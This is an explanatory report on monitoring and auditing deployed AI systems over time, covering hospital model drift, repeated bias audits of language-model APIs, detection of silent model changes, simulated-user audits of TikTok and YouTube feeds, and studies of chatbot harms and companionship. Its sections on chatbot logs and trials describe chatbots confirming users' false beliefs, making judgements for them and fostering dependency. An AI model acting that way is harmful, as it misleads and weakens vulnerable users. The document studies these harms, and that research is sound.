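Most medical AI tools may have no monitoring plan. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools included one, and describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. Some hospitals are building their own systems. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Vanderbilt, and *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework at Stanford Health Care that links alarms to actions.

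An alarm helps patients only if someone has the time and authority to respond. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for a warning and for compulsory action, set according to clinical risk. A sudden, large drift in a tool that decides who needs urgent care might justify suspending it at once. Closer monitoring and recalibration at the next scheduled maintenance may be enough for a slow, small drift in a screening tool. This approach is sensible for each tool, but it gives gradual harms the lowest priority, so the hospital also needs a deadline after which a warning makes action compulsory.

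Switching a system off can cause harm too. Davis and colleagues report that the hospitals using a sepsis model temporarily disabled it after its alerts rose by 43% early in the COVID-19 pandemic. For AI that blocks unsafe output or picks out urgent cases, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends checking before release that a fallback works. *Open questions and research gaps* listed among the unsolved problems whether and when to pause a tool that still works well overall but has become worse for one group.

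Responding to an alarm can also move the baseline. Recalibration in the veterans study brought the predicted risks of death and pneumonia back into line with outcomes, but it did not restore the models' lost accuracy. If a hospital then restarts its chart from the recalibrated model's performance, it will be comparing later results with the lower accuracy. The hospital should keep the original baseline on the chart and record any decision to accept a lower one.

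## Repeated tests from outside

Continuous monitoring relies on records that usually only the operator has. An outside auditor can build a substitute by using the system as a customer would and recording the results. If a model scores whatever anyone submits, as a CV screener does, the auditor can send it the same inputs every few months. A video feed adapts to each viewer, so the auditor has to create simulated viewers.

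### The same founders a year later

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether the results of a bias audit still hold after a year. The study asked language models to act as investors. Each model received a pitch for a language-learning tool and a profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's gender, origin and university. Combining 36 names (three men's and three women's from each of six origin groups) with six universities (Harvard, Oxford, Tsinghua and a less famous university in each of their countries) gave 216 profiles. Because a model's answers vary from call to call, Facchini submitted each profile 25 times, so one run of one model took 5,400 calls.

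The first round, in September 2025, covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. The second, exactly a year later, added a model from Anthropic. The third, five weeks after that, used five new pitches as well as the original. The three rounds took 248,400 calls over 13 months. In the table, the premium is the average investment in founders from the elite universities minus the average investment in the other founders, counting a refusal as zero.

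| Model audited in 2025 | Premium in September 2025 | What happened to it | Premium in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | €16,950 | Still available under the same name | €12,966 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | €32,141 | Shut down on June 1, 2026 | €21,051 (successor) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | €31,421 | Withdrawn on May 14, 2026 from the service Facchini had used | €75,055 (successor) |
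| Mistral Large 2411 | €24,084 | Retired on May 31, 2026 | €19,691 (successor) |

Every model favoured elite founders in every round, though the size of this premium was much less stable. In the third round, the premium was positive for 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and statistically significant for 33.

The premium for elite founders also changed form at DeepSeek. In 2025 the model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and those it funded received €30,435 more than other funded founders. With its successor, the gap in funding rates was 33 points, but the difference among funded founders was only €9,403. A rule based only on the amounts funded founders received would have shown an improvement of two-thirds, even though the overall premium more than doubled.

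Whether a gap appears to grow or shrink can also depend on the unit. Mistral's premium fell by about €4,400, a change small enough to be due to chance. Researchers often divide such a gap by the standard deviation of the amounts so that they can compare models that invest on different scales. By that measure, the premium more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51, because the new model's offers varied much less. An auditor who follows a system over time should report both figures.

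GPT-4.1 is the most informative case, because Facchini requested the same dated version with identical prompts in both years. Its premium fell by about a quarter, and its preference for French over white American founders disappeared. Both changes are statistically significant if each call counts as a separate observation, but neither is if each of the 36 names counts as one. Counting by name is safer for drawing conclusions about founders in general. With names as the observations, the nine effects Facchini measured did change significantly when tested together, so there is better evidence that the whole pattern shifted than that any one bias did.

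The third round helps to separate lasting change from ordinary variation. GPT-4.1's standardised premium rose only from 0.37 to 0.38 in five weeks, after falling by 0.10 over the previous year. In the same five weeks, the premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88. The premium of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol halved from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also swung from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single run. Two audits of such a model a year apart could differ considerably even if nothing lasting had changed. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, too few times to show how much variation is normal.

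### How audit results expire

Facchini distinguishes two ways a model service can change while the customer does nothing. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it is delivered, for example by adding a safety filter or altering the default settings. Anthropic did this in July 2026, when it redeployed Claude Fable 5 with unchanged weights and a new filter. In product drift, the provider replaces the model behind a name or removes it. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

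An auditor who sees only the answers can't tell which of these has occurred. Facchini interprets the change in GPT-4.1 as version drift but cannot prove it, partly because the 2025 records don't show which model actually answered.

Providers decide how much warning customers get. Facchini examined the documents of the five providers and of Together AI, the company that hosted the DeepSeek models. Stated notice periods for established models ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the policy with what happened, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice instead of six. (OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason.)

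By June 1, 2026, less than nine months after the first round, three of the four models were no longer available where Facchini had tested them. This is awkward for any rule that treats an audit as valid for a year, as New York City's law on hiring tools does, because an audit from the first round would still have been valid for more than three months.

The old results correctly suggested that the successors would favour elite founders, but not by how much or at which stage of the decision. Facchini concludes that the whole class of models shares the bias, but that the evidence applies only to one model on one date, and recommends auditing a provider's successive models as a group. But Facchini chose the university premium because it was large and common to all the models, so its persistence is weak evidence that smaller biases persist. The study also does not claim that the premium is unfair,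 since an investor may learn something useful from a founder's degree.

Either way, organisations should request a fixed version of a model where they can, log which model answered each call, keep the exact prompts, and repeat the audit whenever the provider announces a retirement or a redirect. These steps do not cover changes that the provider does not announce.

### Cheap alarms and smaller audits

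An outsider can look for unannounced changes without repeating the whole audit. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Some services reveal the highest of these probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour, asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities. These vary with server load, so the test compares averages. Hourly checks of one model would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods.

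Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 endpoints, each of which is one provider's offering of one model, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occurred at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 42% chance of going a year without one. The rate varied widely by provider, from more than two changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a particular change, though one replied that it made changes regularly.

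The test compared each day's readings with the previous day's, so it had the same kind of moving baseline that hides slow declines in hospital models. It might not have detected a provider shifting its traffic to a cheaper model over several weeks. Only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method from the same group that needs only the ordinary output and keeps a fixed reference. It searches for prompts where the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. At minimum randomness, most prompts always produce the same first token, but these alternate between two. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes in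 eight. A provider's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which customers who requested a small Mistral model were getting a different one twice its size.

Like a hospital's input monitor, these alarms only show when to look more closely. Auditors can also make the full audit that follows cheaper. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, present a method for auditors who already have a large pool of labelled texts:

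1. Send the system a small, balanced batch of texts.
2. Train two stand-in models that both match the answers so far. One makes the gap between groups as large as possible, and the other makes it as small as possible.
3. Send the texts on which the two stand-ins disagree most.
4. Repeat until the range between the two gaps is narrow enough, then take the midpoint as the estimate.

The researchers first tested the method on a hate speech detector that they had deliberately biased. They scored how reliably it rated toxic comments above harmless ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap between groups was about 0.14. The method took 144 queries to estimate that gap to within 0.02 on average, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. The second test, which was closer to an ordinary audit, used GPT-4.1 mini to infer people's professions from their biographies. The method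 then needed 340 queries instead of 1,748 for the same error, and 148 instead of 212 for an error of 0.05. The gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so even an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap itself.

Several auditors can also share the work. A hospital or a charity may have too few cases to measure a gap between groups on its own, and privacy law may stop it from sharing them. In the scheme from *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), each participant queries the model with its own cases and shares only four counts: the number of cases in each of two groups and the number of favourable decisions in each. Adding up the counts gives the same result as a single audit of all the cases. Averaging the participants' separate gaps doesn't, because some participants may have very few cases from one of the groups.

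Auditors who share counts can easily cheat. In a simulation with 20 honest auditors and a true gap of 23 percentage points, two dishonest auditors could invent counts that made the model look fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore split the audit into rounds with a fixed number of queries and give less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. This reduced the error by up to 78% on average. This method might work less well if the model changes during the audit, because honest reports would then become inconsistent too.

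### Simulated users

Some feeds show everyone the same thing. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) followed Reddit's r/popular feed for 11 months without creating any accounts. Most feeds are personal, so auditors create simulated users, often called sock puppets, and record how the system treats them. A typical audit of a video feed has five steps:

1. **Profile.** The auditor opens new accounts with a chosen age, gender and country, usually routing the connection through a server in that country.
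2. **Training.** A program gives each account an interest by searching for certain videos, watching them to the end and perhaps liking them.
3. **Check.** The auditor confirms that the platform has picked up the interest. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) did this for 25 accounts by looking at what TikTok recommended to them, retrained those that failed, and excluded any that failed again. The results then describe only users whose interests the platform has recognised.
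4. **Observation.** The account uses the feed every day according to fixed rules. A control account does the same at the same time, except for the one behaviour that the auditor wants to test.
5. **Classification.** People or software label each recommended video by topic and viewpoint, and the auditor tracks the shares over time.

The control account matters because feeds vary a great deal even when accounts behave identically. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran two accounts that did the same things, and the hashtags on the videos in their feeds overlapped by only 10% on average. If an account that likes cat videos also shares 10% of its hashtags with its control, that alone is not evidence that the likes had any effect.

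When a topic is rare, many of the videos that software flags as being about it can be mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recommended videos are about vaccines, and the software flags all of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. About two-thirds of the 298 flagged videos will be mistakes. The auditor can correct for this by checking a random sample of the flagged videos by hand.

### Sixteen days on TikTok

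The first well-known audits of this kind examined YouTube. They found that following its recommendations led to more and more extreme videos, a pattern known as the rabbit hole. Several later studies found a drift towards popular, mainstream videos instead.

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) compared several topics using the same study design. They ran 68 simulated American users for up to 16 days and recorded more than 80,000 different videos. On the first day, most accounts watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos on one side of one topic: vaccination, climate change, US politics or the claim that the earth is flat. After a day's pause, they used TikTok's main feed for about an hour a day. The researchers used a language model to determine from each video's description and transcript whether the account should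 watch or skip it. On 350 videos the researchers had labelled by hand, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the viewpoint at least 90% of the time.

In one set of 32 accounts, eight for each of four topics, each account had trained only on its assigned topic but also watched cooking videos whenever they appeared. Over 15 days, the feeds of the politics accounts contained 5,117 political videos, which soon made up 60% to 80% of what they saw. The flat-earth accounts got 735 videos on their topic, the vaccination accounts 126 and the climate accounts only six. Cooking videos gradually took over the feeds of those three groups.

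The flat-earth result shows why an audit's length matters. Flat-earth videos became more common at first, and cooking videos overtook them only after about five days. A four-day audit would have reported rising exposure to a conspiracy theory. But the researchers' own rules probably helped push the other topics out, since the accounts liked and bookmarked every cooking video. A viewer with no interest in cooking might have had a different feed.

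Four more accounts were trained on videos from both sides of US politics and then watched any that came from either side. Their feeds leaned heavily to the left, and the lean grew slightly over nine days, from −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale where −1 means every political video is left-leaning. If the scale is the difference between the two sides' shares, the left-leaning share rose from about 85% to 90%. Pecher and colleagues caution that political events in January 2026 may explain this, and that finding a long-term trend would take months.

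An earlier and much larger audit found an imbalance in the other direction. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports 323 experiments, run between April and November 2024, in which accounts in three states watched about 394,000 videos. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their party than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did. The two audits may have reached different results because TikTok changed its algorithm between them, because people posted different videos, or because the audits used different methods.

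Mosnar and colleagues reran older TikTok audits about three years later. The original studies had found that following a creator personalised the feed most. In the rerun, the strongest influence was how long the account watched a video. But when they checked TikTok's records of the accounts, most of the likes and follows were missing, apparently because TikTok doesn't register them on its website as it does in its app. The follows may therefore have seemed to have little effect because TikTok never counted them. Some conclusions also depended on which measure of similarity they used.

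The rerun took about nine person-months, partly because the original code was incomplete or unavailable and the website kept changing. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, also required powerful computers to analyse videos as they played and people to supervise the accounts. Its main data collection lasted only ten days. An audit of gradual harm may need many months, so the auditor should publish the code, the rules and the list of recommended videos, or nobody will be able to repeat it.

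### Real viewers and simulated ones

Simulated users imitate real ones imperfectly. The accounts in the TikTok audit liked every video on their topic and skipped everything else after a second or two, whereas real viewers get bored, change their minds and have several interests at once. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, point out that the imitation is likely to be worse when more than the first few interactions matter. This matters especially for gradual harm, because a small error in the first day's behaviour can alter the next day's feed, and so on for weeks. Simulated users can show what the feed offers a teenager who lingers on diet videos, but they cannot measure exposure because they do not show how many teenagers do this.

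One response is to make the simulation more realistic. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), which examines the Chinese video platforms Douyin and Kwai, used a survey of 683 adolescents to decide how its simulated teenagers should behave. *PersonaAct* (2026) trained AI agents to predict a user's next action from a video's images and sound. On three Chinese platforms, its agents saw a narrower range of videos as they kept watching. Training agents this way is better than giving them a rule such as "like everything with this hashtag", but an agent that predicts single actions well may still behave unlike the real user over thousands of them.

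Auditors can avoid simulation by asking people for their data. Under EU data protection law, users can request their viewing history from a platform and donate it to researchers. *AutoLike* (2025) cites a study in which Savvas Zannettou and colleagues examined the histories of 347 TikTok users who did this. The users left most of the videos unfinished and liked a growing share of recommendations over time. Donated histories can cover years of ordinary use, which no simulated account has yet matched.

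People who volunteer their viewing histories may differ from those who don't, and a video may have been deleted before the researchers can look at it. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) used simulated accounts because they can save each post as it appears. A viewing history also mixes the algorithm's choices with the viewer's. If a man watches more partisan videos each month, YouTube may be steering him towards them, or he may be seeking them out.

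*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) separates the two by combining real histories with paired accounts. Suppose two bots watch the same 100 videos that the man watched, in the same order, so that YouTube has the same information about both. The first bot then watches the videos he chose next, 40% of which are partisan. The second follows YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, and 25% of its videos are partisan, so the man's own choices account for the extra 15 points.

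When the researchers did this with real users' histories, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content on average than the users had chosen. The difference was largest for users who watched the most partisan content. In a second test, bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, and the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos. Homepage recommendations took longer to adjust.

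This is good evidence that YouTube's algorithm was not the main force pushing those users towards partisan videos at the time. But the evidence covers only what happens after the two bots separate. Earlier recommendations may have helped to form the tastes in the shared history, and the method attributes those tastes to the user. If a feed changes what people want over several years, a test with paired bots that start from last month's history will miss most of the effect.

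## Studies of users over weeks and months

Simulated accounts can record what a feed offers, but they can't become lonelier, lose a skill or change their minds. An auditor measuring such harms must study people, and follow them over time if the harms are gradual.

Suppose a messaging app adds an AI companion and an auditor wants to know whether it makes users lonelier. She could search the app's logs for signs of loneliness, which would cover every user but only what they type. She could survey the same users before the launch and six months after it, but a hard winter or a new school year could also change their answers. Or the company could give the companion to a random half of its users. If the two halves differ by more than chance can explain, the companion is very probably the cause. But somebody has to organise and pay for such a trial, and most end after a few weeks.

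### Signs of harm in conversation logs

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could lead people to form false beliefs, make judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which holds the conversation logs.

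They call this disempowerment potential and divide it into three kinds. In reality distortion, the chatbot might confirm a man's belief that his relatives and the police are plotting against him. In value judgement distortion, a woman might let the chatbot decide whether her partner is a bad person. In action distortion, someone might send an ex the exact message the chatbot wrote.

A small language model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model then rated each one from "none" to "severe" for the three kinds of distortion and for four risk factors. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user.

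Chatbot logs rarely record what people did after a conversation. Signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of action distortion, such as regret over a message, in 0.018%. Both figures are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report regret. People sometimes act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. It also cites a study in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

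The overall rates also hide large differences between topics, much as pooling hid gaps between jobs in the hiring study. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic.

To check the model's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. The model's rating matched the person's exactly in 74% of the 350 cases and was within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because on a four-level scale, a model that always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only in severe cases.

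Fifty conversations are also far too few to reveal rare false alarms. If the process wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,500 as severe, it would produce 600 false cases in 1.5 million conversations, more than half of the roughly 1,140 it found for reality distortion. Conversely, the screening step discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have rated moderate or severe on some scale. Sharma and colleagues don't present their rates as precise.

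To look for a trend, they also used more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. They classified every month's conversations with the same method, so a change in method can't explain the rise. A shift towards riskier topics can't explain all of it either, because the rate also rose within those topics.

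Sharma and colleagues leave the cause of the increase open, and the people who leave ratings may have changed. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations in a month, half of them to complain about wrong answers, and 300 of the 10,000 show disempowerment potential. A better model then halves the complaints, so users rate only 7,500 conversations. If 300 still show disempowerment potential, the rate rises from 3% to 4% even though the problem is no more common than before.

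Users gave the flagged conversations more thumbs up than average, even when they had apparently come to believe something false. A company that relied on complaints or satisfaction scores would miss these cases, or count them as successes.

The method's most serious limit for studying gradual harm is that it rates each conversation separately. If someone asked Claude to approve one text message to a friend every day for a year, all 365 conversations might be rated "none" or "mild". The logs would not show whether that person could still write to a friend without help at the end of the year.

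### From 0.07% to 560,000 people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates per user rather than per conversation. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, sets them beside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently reported. Multiplying the two gives the last column:

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Out of 800 million |
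|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows can't be added up because some people appear in more than one. They are also easy to mix up. Gomez and colleagues, who proposed treating such harms as standing conditions, include suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, but OpenAI counts those separately.

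A weekly rate doesn't show how many people a problem affects over a year. If 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if they are the same people every week, to about 29 million, if they are different people each week. The low figure would suggest a small group in lasting trouble, and the high figure a very large group with brief episodes. An auditor would need to follow individual accounts to distinguish between these cases.

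As with rare topics in a video feed, many of the flagged cases may be mistakes, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some. If its method catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.03% of other users, then at a true rate of 0.045% it will flag about 0.07% of users, more than 40% of them by mistake.

Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 345 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical of the world's population, about 2.3 million of them would have had it before using ChatGPT. People with schizophrenia may use ChatGPT less than others, and many will show no signs in a given week, so the comparison doesn't rule out harm from ChatGPT either. The 0.07% figure is consistent with ChatGPT making some people ill, with people turning to it when they are already ill, and with it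 calming them down.

OpenAI estimates that an update in October 2025 reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the problem. This estimate measures the model's behaviour. If the company had first given the update to a random half of users, it could also have checked whether their later messages showed less distress than those of the other half. OpenAI warns that future figures may not be comparable because it keeps refining its definitions and methods. Running the old and new methods side by side for a while would help auditors distinguish a real rise from a change in measurement.

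### Doctors before and after AI

People can also lose a skill they have handed over to a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, at four Polish colonoscopy centres. The centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

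| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided colonoscopies | 795 | 648 |
| Those in which the doctor found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. If it is real, the 19 doctors missed adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, in about 39 patients after the software arrived. That is about two patients per doctor in three months, too few for a doctor to notice, and the patients could not report it.

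The study had no comparison group of centres without the software, so a seasonal effect or an existing downward trend could have caused some of the fall. The patients may also have differed, especially if doctors chose which ones to examine without AI. The odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27% before the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded and 31% after, so those differences are unlikely to explain the fall, though unrecorded ones might.

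A Norwegian trial suggests the opposite. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is a rougher measure than the one used in the Polish study.

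| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers tested them unaided, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the lost skill may return once doctors stop using AI. That would mean the damage isn't permanent, but most hospitals that buy such software intend to keep using it.

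The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it. Perhaps they never relied on it, so their unaided detection had little reason to decline. The less experienced doctors gained months of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same difficulty about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection didn't decline.

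### A year with a chatbot companion

Before-and-after surveys can run much longer than most trials. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being.

Only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. The chatbots would look worse than they are if people whose lives had improved were too busy to reply, and better if those in the deepest trouble had dropped out. The researchers used a statistical correction that models who drops out, but it depends on assumptions about the missing people. They also kept the 108 people who answered the second survey but had given up chatbots, whom an analysis of the app's logs would probably have missed.

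Repeated surveys can also show which change came first. 404 Media describes a study of more than 2,000 people over twelve months. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that people who felt less socially connected tended to use chatbots more for company four months later. So did people who felt emotionally isolated, and they tended to feel more isolated after using chatbots more, which looks like a feedback loop. But heavier use did not predict lower scores on the broader measure of social connection, and the researchers urge caution. An illness that first keeps someone at home with a chatbot and later weakens her friendships would produce the same sequence.

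### Trials of chatbots

Random assignment deals with that problem. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. The MIT Media Lab lists four outcomes: loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

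None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. People who used the chatbot more did worse, whatever condition they were assigned, but they chose how much to use it, so this doesn't show that heavy use harmed them. Lonelier people may have talked to it more, as the year-long survey suggests they do.

The null result also has limits. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it couldn't show whether using a chatbot is worse than not using one. Text and each of the two voices had about 327 people, so a comparison between any two of these groups had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary.) Adjusting for people's starting scores would improve this somewhat, but the trial could easily have missed smaller effects.

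Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very eager for friendship. The researchers made them by adding or subtracting different amounts of a fixed pattern in the numbers the model computes as it writes, which let them raise the dose in equal steps, as in a drug trial. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

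| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to +0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to +0.10) |
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6 points |
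| Wish for AI companionship in future | +6 points |

The warm versions had no effect on people's health on average. People found them less appealing over time but still wanted more of them, which Kirk and colleagues compare to the separation of "wanting" from "liking" in addiction. The moderately warm version had the largest effects on attachment, and the typical chatbot released in 2025 was closer to that version than to any of the other four. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

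The averages may hide a group that fared worse. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they liked the chatbot less as the weeks passed but became sadder when conversations ended. Roughly 25% of people who got a warm version fell into this group, against 21% of those who got a cold one, or about one more person for every 23 who got the warm version. Among those who also discussed personal matters, the difference was one more person for every 11.

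This is a warning sign rather than a diagnosis. Participants rated their sadness only four times, so some will have ended up in the group by chance. The rise in sadness also came mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access to the chatbot. That sadness could reflect addiction, but people can also feel sad when something they enjoy is ending.

In a smaller two-week trial, 296 new university students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only those who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. If a chatbot takes up time that people would have spent with each other, it could leave them lonelier even if no single conversation harms them. However,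 pooled trials of chatbots designed as mental health treatment show a modest average benefit.

### Experiments on social media feeds

Researchers have run much larger experiments on feeds, though many measured politics rather than well-being. Around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace some users' usual ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly.

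An experiment on X (formerly Twitter), published in 2026 by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, suggests why. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions on several issues to the right. For example, they became about five percentage points more likely to prioritize the issues Republicans care about most. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

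The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. If so, a trial that switches off an algorithm for people who have used it for years can find no effect even though the algorithm changed them, because the change persists. Auditors should therefore be wary of null results from such trials. The best subjects would be new users, who are hard to find for a platform that almost everyone has already tried.

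Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues showed in 2025 that outsiders can run such experiments without the platform's help. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 X users let software reorder their feeds for ten days. The software moved posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms either up or down. Users' feelings towards the other party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale when these posts were moved down, and cooled by about as much when they were moved up.

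The best evidence on well-being comes from people who stopped using a platform. Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported in 2025 on about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for money before the 2020 election. Those who stayed off Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on a combined measure of happiness, anxiety and depression than those who stayed off for one week. The difference for Instagram was 0.04 standard deviations.

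### When a small effect matters

An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile. A harm of that size is easy to dismiss, and many trials could not detect it. A trial with two equal groups needs about 6,300 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations.

Those who take such effects seriously point to the number of people involved. Suppose doctors would treat anyone whose distress is at least two standard deviations above average, which is about 2.3% of people if distress follows a bell curve. If an app raises everyone's distress by only 0.05 standard deviations, the share rises to about 2.6%. Among ten million users, that is about 28,000 more people needing treatment.

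The harm may also fall on only a few users. An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that everyone is slightly worse off, or that 5% of users are worse off by a full standard deviation and the rest are fine. These cases call for very different responses, but they look the same in a trial that reports only averages. Looking at subgroups helps if the researchers name them in advance, but if they search through dozens afterwards, they will probably find one that looks vulnerable by chance.

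Sceptics have good arguments too. Participants in these trials usually know what they are getting, so someone who gives up Facebook may feel better because she expects to. Small biases like that can produce an effect of 0.06 as easily as a real harm can. Small benefits also add up across millions of users, so anyone who counts small harms has to count small benefits as well. People also adapt to what they use. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm chatbots improved people's mood after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month, and small harms could shrink in the same way.

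What matters most for gradual harm is what happens after the trial ends. Here are three ways in which an effect of 0.04 standard deviations at four weeks could continue:

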